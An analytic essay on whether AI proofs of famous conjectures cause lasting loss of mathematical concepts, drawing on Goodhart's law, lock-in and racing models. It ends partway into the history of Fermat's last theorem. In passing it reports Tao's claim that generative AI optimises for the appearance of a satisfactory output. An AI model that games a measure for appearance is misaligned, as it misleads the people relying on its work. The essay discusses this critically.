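# Whether searching for the proof of one conjecture prevents other mathematical discoveries

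## The argument and its premises

A mathematical problem can have several solutions, and some can lead to more new mathematics than others, so a search that stops at the first solution may leave other discoveries unmade. How often this happens and whether the loss lasts became practical questions in 2026, when AI systems settled a series of well-known open problems. These included the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that its proof, produced in November, consisted of 17 million lines of computer code.

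A small puzzle shows how two proofs of the same thing can differ. Cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each lying on two adjacent squares. No arrangement works. One way to prove this is to have a computer try every arrangement and record that all of them fail. Another takes a few lines. Every domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both arguments are complete proofs. The enumeration concerns this one board and ends there. The colouring works at once for every board with an even number of squares to a side, and the trick of colouring and counting carries over to tiles of other shapes. It also raises a new question: if one removes a black square and a white square instead,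 does a covering always exist? (It does, as the mathematician Ralph Gomory showed.)

Before anyone had either argument, the claim that no covering exists was a conjecture, meaning a precise mathematical statement that people believe or suspect is true but have not proved or disproved. A proof is a chain of logical steps that establishes the statement and makes it a theorem. A counterexample is a single case that shows a general statement is false, and here one successful covering would have been enough. A proof or a counterexample settles a conjecture, and a route is one line of argument that can lead to either. The colouring trick and Gomory's question are by-products, meaning concepts, methods or questions that arise during work on a conjecture and are useful beyond it. A goal-directed search is one rewarded only for settling a statement fixed in advance. Examples are the work of a mathematician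 who wants only the prize money and that of an AI system whose score rises only when a checking program accepts its proof.

### The five premises

The argument that goal-directed search costs mathematics some of its discoveries needs all of the following.

1. Several routes can settle the same conjecture.
2. The routes differ in their by-products.
3. A goal-directed search takes the route that it reaches first or most cheaply.
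4. Once the conjecture is settled, researchers explore the other routes less.
5. Nobody finds the by-products of those routes in some other way.

Hardly anyone disputes that many theorems have several proofs. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) makes the related point that a proof gives only an upper bound on how hard a theorem is, since someone may find a simpler one later. But the premise also requires that someone be able to find the alternative proofs, and for some theorems this may not be possible. All known proofs of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any flat map, rely on a computer to check a long list of cases.

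In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) recalls working for years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, and says that the solution opened many lines of work to others, including Cohn. Cohn values the insight in a solution more than the fact that somebody has solved the problem, and says that AI proofs are often messy and poorly motivated, though they may contain new and important ideas. The computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) is more impressed, and reports in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that the systems Sahai has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas". If that is typical, the route a machine takes to a proof may have by-products as good as those of the routes it doesn't take.

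Experiments can test the third premise, both with simple search algorithms and with language models. They need to show more than a preference for easy routes, because the easy route is often also the fruitful one. In the chessboard problem, the colouring argument is far easier for a person than trying all the arrangements by hand, but a computer can easily enumerate them. Human limits may thus have pushed mathematicians towards concepts while they had no other way to solve a hard problem. The worry arises because a machine without those limits can do without the concepts.

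The evidence relevant to the fourth premise is historical and statistical. It covers what happened to fields after their main problem was solved and what researchers worked on afterwards. The fifth premise is the hardest to examine because it concerns discoveries that did not happen. Independent rediscovery counts against it, and so would AI systems that find concepts without a set target. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to open up a rapidly expanding mathematical landscape, which people will then explore and interpret. Those people might well find a by-product that was missed on the way to one theorem.

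In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) raises another objection to the argument. He argues that mathematicians had worked on the most famous problems for decades before any machine did, so the search should already have produced whatever benefits it had to offer. This is a fair point about routes that people had explored thoroughly. It is weaker for routes that depend on tools nobody has built yet, since those produce their by-products late, and we can't infer from a conjecture's age how many such routes remain.

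The first three premises imply only that a given proof may lack something another proof would have had, which has always been true of proofs. The last two imply that the loss is lasting. All the premises are also matters of degree. If, for illustration, an alternative route has a valuable by-product and each of the last three premises holds independently in half of all cases, mathematics loses one in eight such by-products.

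### Four places where a route can be lost

Routes can drop out inside a single search, in the training of the system, in the research community after the proof, and in the choice of problems. These cases are worth separating because evidence about one is weak evidence about the others, and the remedies differ.

During a search, an AI system starts many lines of argument and abandons most of them. Human mathematicians do the same, but they remember and discuss some of what they abandoned. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) notes that authors help their readers by describing false starts as well as insights, whereas current AI tools, especially proprietary ones, are opaque about how they reached a solution. The loss of these abandoned attempts is probably the easiest to repair, since a company could publish them and a second run may go a different way.

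Training can have a wider effect. Many systems are trained by reinforcement learning that rewards a language model when a checker accepts its answer or proof. A checker that only tests correctness gives the enumeration and the colouring the same score. If enumeration succeeds more often, training may make it more frequent and colouring rarer. Every later search by that system would then start with the same bias toward enumeration, so running it again would help much less.

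In the research community, the obstacle is credit. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) describes announcing a theorem as an informal remark in a conference talk and never writing out the proof, hoping that some young mathematician would make it part of a broader theory. Bessis now thinks the announcement "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". A full proof by a machine would presumably weaken that incentive at least as much. Cohn observes that mathematicians get less credit for following up or polishing a discovery, even when they understand it better, and expects this norm to change. To change it, Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the sort of academic credit that new proofs have had. Even Gans, who points out that nothing stops people from working on a solved problem as though it were open, concedes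 that the direct incentive to do so has gone.

The choice of problems can prevent discoveries even if no proof ever appears, because a by-product can go unfound while everyone, human or machine, is working on something else. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026), contrasts a "checklist model", in which progress means proving the statements people have listed as major problems, with a "generative encounter model", in which progress is open-ended and tied to human purposes. Lists favour problems that are already famous. An interactive commentary on Bessis's essay *The Fall of the Theorem Economy*, published under the same title as the essay, quotes Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Scholze says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that one has to detect the problems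 on which progress will require a new key concept. A problem can be famous and easy to check without requiring a new concept.

### Problem solving as a proxy

Tao's version of the worry is the most developed in 2026, and it is broader than the five premises. He lists several goals of mathematics, including solving problems, developing theories and techniques, understanding the world and training the next generation. Historically, progress on one usually meant progress on the rest. Someone working on a hard problem would invent a technique, a community would form around it, students would learn it, and the theory would turn out to have uses elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore treat solved problems as a proxy for progress on the other goals and leave those goals unstated.

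Heavy optimisation of a proxy can break its link to the thing it stands for. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy. Tao quotes it in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to trigger it. The first is that generative AI optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output, which makes it unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing measured. The second is that the AI industry has financial reasons to chase achievements that are easy to quote and to benchmark. The first reason is weaker when a computer checks every step, as with proofs in the programming language Lean, because an output that passes is then a real proof. But Lean does not check whether the proof contributes to a useful theory.

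In September, Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists that applied the same reasoning to AI companies (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The medallists warned that mass production of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground". The following month, Tao argued in his lecture slides (*Math 2.0*, 2026) that the proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce and has become misaligned because they are now abundant.

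*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies how badly the relationship between a measure and its goal can break down, using a very simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. When the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law appears. For instance, if G and ξ are independent and both normal with mean zero, the expected value of G given that M = m is m multiplied by σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²), where σ_G² and σ_ξ² are the variances of G and ξ. A higher score therefore still means more of the goal on average, although the expected increase in G is smaller than the increase in M. But if ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, the very highest scores come mostly from the discrepancy, and among them M and G are negatively correlated. A follow-up, *The Strong,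 Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), adds that the dependence between G and ξ can also matter a great deal.

We cannot tell from the adage alone which of two cases applies. If AI systems settle more famous conjectures by somewhat less fruitful routes, mathematical theory still grows, but by less per conjecture. If the methods that settle the most conjectures are exactly those that need no new concepts, the gap between the number of conjectures settled and the growth of theory widens as that growth falls, and counting solved problems could be badly misleading.

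### When the definition matters more than the theorem

Bessis gives an example of the gap from personal experience. In a preprint on Garside categories, part of an algebraic theory that grew out of the study of braids, Bessis proved Theorem 0.5. Bessis says the theorem was shockingly easy to state and to prove, and that the hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding a framework in which to express it. Bessis regards Definitions 2.4 and 9.3 as the preprint's real innovation. The preprint was never published in a journal, but its language was later used in a 700-page book on the subject.

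Bessis, however, made his name by proving the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. The conjecture is roughly that certain spaces built from reflections have no topological structure beyond that of the loops one can draw in them. Definition 9.3 was a "magic ingredient" in the proof. Bessis describes the David who solved the conjecture as a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

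Nothing was lost in this case, because Bessis reached the theorem by way of the definition. But the example suggests that a system that reached the same theorem by a long calculation would have won the same prize, and that the K(π,1) conjecture would then have given nobody a reason to write Definition 9.3. This is still one mathematician's judgement of their own work, and another episode from the same research is evidence against the fifth premise. *The Fall of the Theorem Economy* recounts that, while working on the conjecture, Bessis came up with a notion called divided Garside categories. It felt like a stroke of genius, but turned out to be essentially equivalent to an existing construction in algebraic K-theory, an entirely different branch of mathematics. If Bessis had never thought of it, mathematics would still have had the idea, though not the link between the two fields.

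### First proofs and right proofs

Tao also gives the first reply to the argument. After a theorem is first proved, mathematicians usually keep working to understand, simplify and generalise it. Tao divides the path from open problem to textbook into five stages: someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up so that others can follow it, the community digests and accepts it, and the result enters the standard theory of its field. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians can then explore routes that the original search skipped, and find the by-products of those routes. They even have an advantage over the original researchers, because they no longer risk spending years on a false statement.

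I would not call this reply decisive, and Tao does not offer it as a guarantee.

Digestion takes expert labour, and Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can check them, write them up or work them into definitive form. Canonicalization is the slowest of the five stages and, in Tao's view, the one that AI tools are least able to speed up. Improving a proof is also different from replacing it. Someone who uses symmetry to cut the number of cases in the chessboard enumeration ends up with a shorter enumeration. To find the colouring, someone has to look for another route to a known answer.

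Tao therefore wants mathematicians to care less about who proves a result first and more about digesting the proof. One suggested rule of thumb is that a proof no human can properly explain should count as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. If mathematicians adopted this rule, part of the reward for a conjecture would remain available after a machine had settled it, which would somewhat weaken the fourth premise.

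### Delay and foreclosure

If digestion works but takes decades, mathematicians find the by-product late rather than never. Let a be the date on which they would have found it if the conjecture had stayed open or another route had settled it, and let b be the date on which they actually find it. If b is later than a, the delay is b − a. Foreclosure means that mathematicians do not find, within a stated period or ever, a by-product they would otherwise have found. For a period ending at date T, this means that a is on or before T and b is after T.

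Suppose that a is 2035 and b is 2050, a delay of 15 years. The by-product should count as foreclosed in a forecast that runs to 2040 but not in one that runs to 2060. Two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether AI proofs "prevent" discoveries because neither has specified a period. Permanent foreclosure, where b never comes, is a much stronger claim. It is hard to test because a late discovery would refute it for that by-product, but no amount of waiting would confirm it.

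The date a is an estimate that depends on what would have happened without the AI proof. People would have had a long time to stumble on by-products if the conjecture had stayed open for another century, but almost none if a human was about to settle it by much the same route. The date b may also be earlier than a, because an AI proof may free researchers for other work or give them a tool they lacked. A forecast of the net effect has to include those cases.

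## Theory: when a shorter proof delays or prevents another discovery

An AI proof can delay, prevent or hasten the discovery of a by-product, depending on how it changes the chance of that discovery each year. The following example, including its percentages, is invented to show the arithmetic. Two routes can settle a conjecture. Route A is a long computation that takes little effort and yields nothing further. Route B takes a lot of effort because it needs a new theory, which would later be useful in other fields. While the conjecture is open, mathematicians have a 10% chance each year of finding route B. Then an AI system settles the conjecture by route A.

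Interest may now fall because the prize is gone, and the yearly chance of finding B may drop to 4%. Or AI may make exploring so easy that people look for other proofs, and the chance may rise to 20%. If the chance is p every year, the probability that nobody has found B after T years is (1 − p)^T, and the average wait is 1/p years.

| After the AI proof | Yearly chance of finding B | Average wait | B still unfound after 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years |
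|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 10 years | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Interest falls | 4% | 25 years | 66% | 29% | 9% |
| Exploring becomes cheap | 20% | 5 years | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

The same proof sets the theory back by 15 years on average or brings it forward by five, depending on whether it lowers or raises the yearly chance of discovery. The quality of the AI proof matters only through its effect on how many people keep looking and how well they look.

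A problem can lose attention while AI tools make each remaining hour of work on it more productive. Suppose the yearly chance of a discovery is roughly the hours spent multiplied by what each hour achieves. If 60% of the hours are lost, a 10% chance falls to 4%, and AI tools would have to make the remaining hours two and a half times as productive to restore it.

The average chance of finding a theory can rise even as more theories go undiscovered. Suppose that AI proofs settle many such conjectures, and that the yearly chance of finding the theory falls from 10% to 4% for half of them and rises to 20% for the other half. The average chance rises to 12%, yet after 30 years almost 15% of the theories are still missing, compared with 4% if nothing had changed. Mathematicians would have found nearly all the theories in the second half within 30 years anyway, so the higher chance adds few discoveries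 there, while the lower chance leaves many more theories missing from the first half.

If a human would otherwise have found route A ten years later, interest would have fallen then anyway, and 15% of the theories would be missing after 30 years even without the AI proof. The AI proof would therefore be responsible for only about 14 of the 29 percentage points in the table.

### From delay to permanent loss

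However small p is, (1 − p)^T approaches zero as T grows. Even at 4% a year, fewer than two theories in a hundred remain undiscovered after a century. So if the chance of discovery stays constant and positive, a theory can be delayed but not permanently lost.

B can be lost permanently only if the yearly chance of finding it falls toward zero quickly enough. If the chances in successive years are p₁, p₂, p₃, …, all below 100%, the probability that nobody ever finds B is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is above zero only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … has a finite sum. For example, if the chance starts at 4% and shrinks by a tenth each year as the people who cared about the problem retire, the chances add up to 0.4, and the probability that nobody ever finds B is about 67%.

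If the chance of finding B declines more slowly, from 4% in the first year to half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit and somebody eventually finds B. But the chance that anyone has found it would reach 50% only after about 18 million years, so for practical purposes B is lost in this case too.

### Why the cheap route may be the barren one

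The example assumes that the easier route yields nothing. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, by the mathematician Asvin G. (2026), suggests why this might often be true. People wanted to know whether one could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Each failed attempt ruled out one walk but revealed almost nothing about the others. Euler noticed a pattern in the failures. A walker who enters a landmass must also leave it, so every landmass except the first and last needs an even number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four had an odd number. Counting the connections at each point settles every problem of this kind, and this count, now called the point's degree, became a basic concept of graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines.

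There are only 5,040 orders in which to cross seven bridges. As with the chessboard, a computer can check them all without ever needing the concept of degree. In Asvin G.'s account, mathematicians learn from a long run of uninformative failures that their existing vocabulary is inadequate, and this prompts them to look for a new concept. A solver that succeeds before getting stuck doesn't have that reason to look for one.

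The same account also gives a reason to expect goal-directed search to produce concepts. A proof of ten steps with a hundred options at each step has 100^10 possible paths, far too many to try, and a good concept makes each step of the search much more informative. A machine whose only goal is to settle a hard conjecture may therefore need to invent one. The danger that it will find a proof without a new concept is greatest for problems that have just come within reach of brute computation, and faster computers bring more problems within reach. Search algorithms can also face deceptive goals, where steps that look like progress lead away from the solution, so aiming directly at the goal makes even the goal harder to reach.

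### Path dependence

The chance of finding B keeps shrinking only if one year's neglect causes more neglect the next. Economists call such processes path-dependent, meaning that what people do later depends on the order of earlier events. W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published a revised version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

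One of Arthur's examples is the competition between petrol and steam cars. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer petrol or steam. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from experience. In a numerical example from *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, a buyer gets a payoff of 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, and every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its payoff.

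At first everyone buys what they prefer, so petrol's lead rises and falls like the score in a coin-tossing game. But if petrol gets more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer steam get more out of petrol. From then on everybody buys petrol and the lead only grows, which is called lock-in. Steam can win in the same way, and one of the two is certain to win eventually. Each has an even chance at the start, but if petrol gets ten buyers ahead, its chance rises to about three in four. The same buyers arriving in a different order could have produced the opposite result.

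With diminishing returns, by contrast, each adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out. Buyers then turn to whichever technology is behind, so neither can get far ahead and their market shares even out.

The market can also settle on the worse technology when luck plays no part. In another version of the model, all buyers have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten earlier users. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten, so the two would be equal if each had 30 earlier users. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A better for the second buyer, and nobody ever chooses B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, where B would have been worth 31. This resembles a choice between a method that gives results at once and a theory that takes a long time to build.

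### What could cause lock-in in mathematics

Unlike a railway, which has to choose one gauge (the distance between its rails), mathematics can keep any number of proofs of the same theorem, and a proof by route A destroys nothing that route B needs. A single theorem also gives no increasing returns, since one proof is enough to settle it. Lock-in would have to concern methods, which mathematicians reuse. For it to occur, the method behind route A would have to improve relative to the method behind route B as mathematicians use it to settle more conjectures.

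Puffert lists three conditions for lock-in, which come from the economist Paul David. The parts of a system have to fit together, a technique has to become more useful as more people use it, and investments have to be hard to reverse. David counted human skills as well as equipment among these investments.

Attention to a method could meet the condition about common use, because when many people know a method, they write textbooks about it, prove auxiliary results that others can use, and can referee papers that use it. But the easiest results of a popular method run out, and a mathematician who wants to be first has a reason to work where there are fewer competitors. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, and the answer probably differs between fields.

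Mathematicians' careers meet the other two conditions. A mathematician may spend years learning a theory and will not readily start again with another. That alone would keep a theory in use only for a working lifetime, just as an obsolete machine stays in use only until it wears out. Railway gauges have lasted much longer because companies replace track and trains at different times, so each new train has to fit the old track and each new track the old trains. The careers of advisers and students overlap in a similar way, so a student tends to learn a method that the adviser can teach and that the people who hire mathematicians can judge.

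AI systems that learn from published proofs could add a faster feedback loop. If route A's method fills the literature, later systems learn it better, use it more often and publish more examples of it. The loop again differs from the railway case, because a developer can retrain a system on a different mixture of proofs much more easily than anyone can retrain a generation of mathematicians, and the older papers are still available. The loop is more worrying if all the leading systems learn from the same sources.

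In Arthur's model, lock-in can fail if the benefits of further adoption level off, because both technologies can then survive. In mathematics, attention to route B would fall for a time and then settle at a low but positive level, causing a long delay, as in the 4% row of the table. B would be lost permanently only if the benefits of staying with route A kept growing, or if the last people able to find B disappeared without successors.

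Puffert describes a more general objection from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. If people can foresee that B will be better, somebody has a reason to help it through the early stage. For example, the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and make a profit later. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the standard example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies in which its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, had an advantage of only 2% to 6%. Puffert replies that the people making the early choices usually can't see the later payoffs.

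Both remedies seem weak in mathematics. Nobody owns a theory, so nobody can recover the cost of its early development from later users, although a foundation could pay that cost. Foresight is also poor. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, the mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026) give the example of Kazhdan's Property (T), a condition on how a group can act as a set of symmetries. It looked obscure at first, and even Kazhdan's original paper did not fully show how much the property would explain.

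In Arthur's model, a small subsidy can change the outcome early on but has no effect once one technology is far enough ahead. If lock-in also occurs in mathematics, a modest reward for second proofs might do most to prevent it soon after the first proof, while people who know the problem are still working on related ones.

### Racing for the quick result

Competition can keep people away from route B even before anyone has a proof. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows that firms pursue inefficient research because they race toward easy but less valuable discoveries, and because they work on difficult inventions from which they can keep a larger share of the benefit to society. The racing effect is easy to calculate in a later model, presented in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022).

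Their example is a pandemic in which firms can work on a vaccine, which is slow to develop, or a treatment, which is quick. The vaccine is worth 10 and the treatment 6 if developed first. Each partly replaces the other, so whichever comes second is worth half as much. Developing the vaccine first gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, while developing the treatment first gives 6 + 5 = 11, so the vaccine should come first.

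Suppose also that a firm working on the treatment succeeds at twice the rate of a firm working on the vaccine, and that waiting costs almost nothing. A firm without rivals will make both inventions and keep all the proceeds, so it starts with the vaccine. If there are four firms and all start with the vaccine, each expects a quarter of 13, or 3.25. A firm that switches to the treatment works at a rate of 2 against its rivals' combined rate of 3, so it finishes first with probability 2/5. It then earns 6 immediately and has a one-in-four chance of earning the remaining 5. If a rival finishes the vaccine first, the firm still has a one-in-four chance of earning the remaining 3. Its expected payoff is 2/5 × (6 + 5/4) + 3/5 × 3/4 = 3.35, which is more than 3.25, so it switches and the firms no longer all start with the vaccine. With two firms, switching would not have paid, and with three, a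 firm would have been indifferent.

Rivals make the difference because every firm can compete for whatever comes next, so each counts only its own share of it. The same reasoning applies to a theory that opens up later work. Whoever builds it bears the cost, and everyone can use it. In general, the incentive to switch grows with the term

(N − 1)(λ_q π_q − λ_s π_s),

where N is the number of firms, λ is the rate of success of one firm, π is the payoff for being first, and q and s stand for the quick and the slow project. Higher rewards attract more firms and thereby make the distortion worse. A larger prize for a famous conjecture could thus push people further towards quick routes.

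The result requires that the firms know both projects in advance, along with their difficulty and value. The projects must be partial substitutes, and the quick one must earn more per unit of time (λ_q π_q > λ_s π_s). The firms must also receive the full value of what they invent. Bryan and colleagues assume this to separate the effects of racing from the problem that inventors capture too little of the benefit.

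This model only partly describes AI laboratories racing for famous problems. A proof by route A takes away most of the credit for a later proof by route B, so the two are substitutes as sources of publicity. But there are only a few leading laboratories, and the racing term is small when N is small. A laboratory also usually can't choose between the routes at the outset, because it doesn't yet know either. The model better describes the choice between problems, since a laboratory can guess which conjectures are close to a solution. But a laboratory that can attempt hundreds of problems at once has less need to choose. Hadari and Koberda count nearly 400 families of problems in OpenAI's October 2026 release of more than 700 manuscripts.

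The assumption about rewards fits worst. A laboratory gets its publicity for settling the conjecture, whichever route it takes, and earns little from a theory that other people use decades later. If both routes bring the same reward, even a laboratory with no rivals will prefer the quick one. Racing would then be the smaller part of the problem, as some evidence from medicine suggests. Bryan and colleagues estimated that in the first half of 2020 an ideal planner would have had 74% more firms working on Covid-19 vaccines. Only 10.2% of that gap remained when they assumed that firms earned the full social value of their inventions.

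The preference for difficult inventions that Bryan and Lemus describe could have the opposite effect, because a laboratory may take on a very hard conjecture to get undisputed credit, and hard conjectures are more likely to need new concepts. They conclude that a policy to correct the direction of research has to account for the inventions that people could have made but didn't, which ordinary patents and prizes do not do. To do this in mathematics, a prize committee would have to know the value of the theory behind route B before anyone had developed it.

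### Necessary and contingent concepts

In all these models, a search may or may not produce route B's theory. Hadari and Koberda define this property precisely and propose to measure it. They start from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's description of mathematical practice as a language L, accepted statements S, accepted forms of reasoning R, important questions Q, and standards and aims M. They add the community's capacities κ, such as memory, computing power and the ability to form abstractions. In their view, much of the visible AI output so far has enlarged S without comparable changes in L, Q or M.

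A developmental history is a record of how a practice changes, including the concepts the community forms and its failed attempts. It includes failures because an obstacle shared by several attempts can become a new concept, as happened with Euler's bridges. A history is successful if it achieves a stated goal, Ξ, such as settling a given conjecture.

A concept ξ is developmentally necessary for the goal if every sufficiently extended successful history eventually produces it or an equivalent. Let F(h, T, ξ) mean that ξ has appeared in history h by time T, and let h range over successful histories. Necessity then means

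∀h ∃T_h F(h, T_h, ξ),

that is, for every history there is a time by which the concept has appeared. The time may differ from one history to the next. A stronger version requires a single deadline for all of them:

∃T ∀h F(h, T, ξ).

A concept ξ is developmentally contingent if it appears in one successful history but not in another. Over a fixed period T, this means that F(h₁, T, ξ) is true and F(h₂, T, ξ) is false for some successful histories h₁ and h₂. Hadari and Koberda add that a concept can be contingent over a finite period and still appear in every history that continues long enough. A by-product that has not appeared by a certain date may therefore be delayed rather than permanently lost.

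In the invented example, route A has settled the conjecture, so every history from then on counts as successful. If the chance of discovering B's theory is a constant 4% a year, there is no date by which every history contains it. The theory is therefore contingent over 30 years but as good as necessary in the long run, because it eventually appears in all histories except a set with probability zero.

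Since nobody can inspect every possible history, there is also a statistical version, based on the probability π that a concept is present at time T, given that the community has achieved the goal by then and that observers can tell whether the concept is present. The concept is statistically contingent if 0 < π < 1. In the example, π after 30 years is 71% if interest has fallen and 99.9% if exploring has become easy. The concept is contingent in both cases, so the label is not very informative without the value of π. Hadari and Koberda call the condition 0 < π < 1 a minimal criterion.

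Missing a contingent concept is not always a loss, because the concept may be useless. Hadari and Koberda therefore also define an abstraction as developmentally productive if it substantially affects later inquiry. One of their open questions is whether there are productive abstractions that communities could reach but rarely do. Goal-directed search is supposed to lose by-products of this kind.

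The capacities κ also matter, because some concepts may appear reliably only in communities with certain limits or abilities. The degree of a point may be one of them, since a community that can list every order of crossing hardly needs it. Greater capacity, such as more computing power, could therefore make some concepts rarer, but it can also let a community form concepts that a weaker one never would.

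### The translation problem

Observers can say that a concept is missing from a history only if they would recognise it in an unfamiliar form. One community might draw a graph as points and lines and count the lines that meet at a point. Another might represent the same graph as a table, with a 1 wherever two points are connected and a 0 elsewhere, and add up the numbers in a row. Both have found the degree of a point, but their records would look quite different. Human mathematicians also run into this problem, as Bessis did with divided Garside categories.

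Hadari and Koberda describe a partial translation as a pair of maps, one in each direction, between selected formulas of two languages. A faithful translation preserves what follows from what. If Γ is a set of premises, φ a conclusion and τ the translation from the first language to the second, then

Γ ⊢₁ φ if and only if τ(Γ) ⊢₂ τ(φ),

where ⊢₁ and ⊢₂ mean that the conclusion follows by the reasoning that each community accepts. Translating a formula into the other language and back must also give something provably equivalent to the original. Even this is not enough to compare concepts, because two communities can accept equivalent statements and organise them quite differently.

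When observers fail to find a translation of a concept, researchers have no general way to tell whether the concept is absent or present in a form that nobody has recognised. Each comparison can therefore end in "present", "absent" or "unresolved", and researchers have to report how many are unresolved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 communities settle a conjecture and that the theory is present in 50, absent in 10 and unresolved in 40. The estimate of π from the resolved cases is 50/60, or 83%, but the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If observers record an unrecognised equivalent as absent, a discovery that the community made will look lost. The same mistake could affect the claim that AI proofs prevent discoveries.

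### An experiment with finite graphs

The most ambitious version of the proposal is to build perhaps a thousand isolated communities of AI agents, let them develop mathematics under different conditions, and compare the concepts they form. A smaller first experiment would use several communities that study elementary properties of finite graphs. These communities would share goals that outsiders can check, but start with different vocabularies, memory and ways of cooperating.

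The first community would have to keep an explicit record of its examples, conjectures and tentative connections, which Hadari and Koberda call an investigative model. The second could keep such a record but would not be told to. The third would concentrate on formal proof search and have no designated lasting record. The researchers would try to hold computing resources equal and compare the communities' theorems, concepts and failed attempts. They could store the relations between concepts as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two items, as Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman propose for proofs.

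The proof-search community is the closest to a system rewarded only for settling statements. If it reached the same goals with fewer useful concepts, that would support the view that how a search is organised affects its by-products. Hadari and Koberda caution that such a small experiment would not establish that any familiar concept is contingent, and that a community without an explicit record might still have an implicit one. They see the experiment mainly as a test of whether the measurements make sense.

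Present-day language models have already been trained on texts about graphs. This is a serious difficulty, because a community that seems to discover the degree of a point may only be reproducing it from the training material. Hadari and Koberda discuss this problem for another experiment, in which communities would learn only from mathematics written before a certain date and then continue on their own. Telling an existing model to forget later mathematics would not be enough, so the researchers would have to control the training material from the start.

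The graph experiment would need another comparison to measure the effect of a finished proof. The researchers could give half of the communities a barren proof of a conjecture, leave the conjecture open for the others, and count how many in each half developed the richer theory within a fixed period. Comparing the two counts would estimate, for artificial communities, the change in probability that the invented example assumes. If the true shares of communities without the theory were as far apart as 29% and 4%, a few dozen communities in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. The result might not apply to human mathematicians, because members of artificial communities have no careers to protect unless the researchers simulate them.

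## History: theories that grew from attempts on a conjecture

Mathematicians often explain why hard problems matter with two stories: Ernst Kummer invented ideal numbers in the 1840s while trying to prove Fermat's last theorem, and Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1960s in order to prove the Weil conjectures. If both stories are true, an easy early proof might have kept mathematicians from discovering a great deal. The stories test two premises of the argument: that different routes to a conjecture produce different by-products, and that nobody would have found those by-products in some other way. The Weil conjectures fit the argument more closely, because Grothendieck's student Pierre Deligne finished the proof without the part of the plan that Grothendieck valued most.

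### Two ways to factor six

Fermat's last theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in the 1630s. A natural attack for odd n is to factor the left side with the help of a complex number r whose nth power is 1 (and no lower power is):

xⁿ + yⁿ = (x + y)(x + ry)(x + r²y)…(x + rⁿ⁻¹y).

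The product is an nth power. If the factors have no common divisor, each should also be an nth power, apart from trivial multipliers, and that condition is strong enough to work towards a contradiction. This inference about the factors is valid for ordinary whole numbers, because each splits into primes in only one way, but it can fail in larger number systems.

The standard example uses the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Here

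6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

None of these four factors splits further. The norm of a + b√−5 is a² + 5b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The four factors have norms 4, 9, 6 and 6, so a proper factor of any of them would have norm 2 or 3, but a² + 5b² is never 2 or 3. Six therefore has two different factorisations. The step that the Fermat argument needs also fails in this system. The numbers 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 have no common divisor and their product is 9, a perfect square, but neither is a square or the negative of a square.

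On 1 March 1847 Gabriel Lamé presented the Paris Academy with a proof for all exponents based on the factorisation with r. *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Corry, 2007) recounts that Joseph Liouville, who had suggested the factorisation to Lamé, was among those who doubted the proof. On 24 May Liouville read out a letter from Kummer, who had shown in an 1844 article that numbers built from r can factor in more than one way. This first happens at exponent 23.

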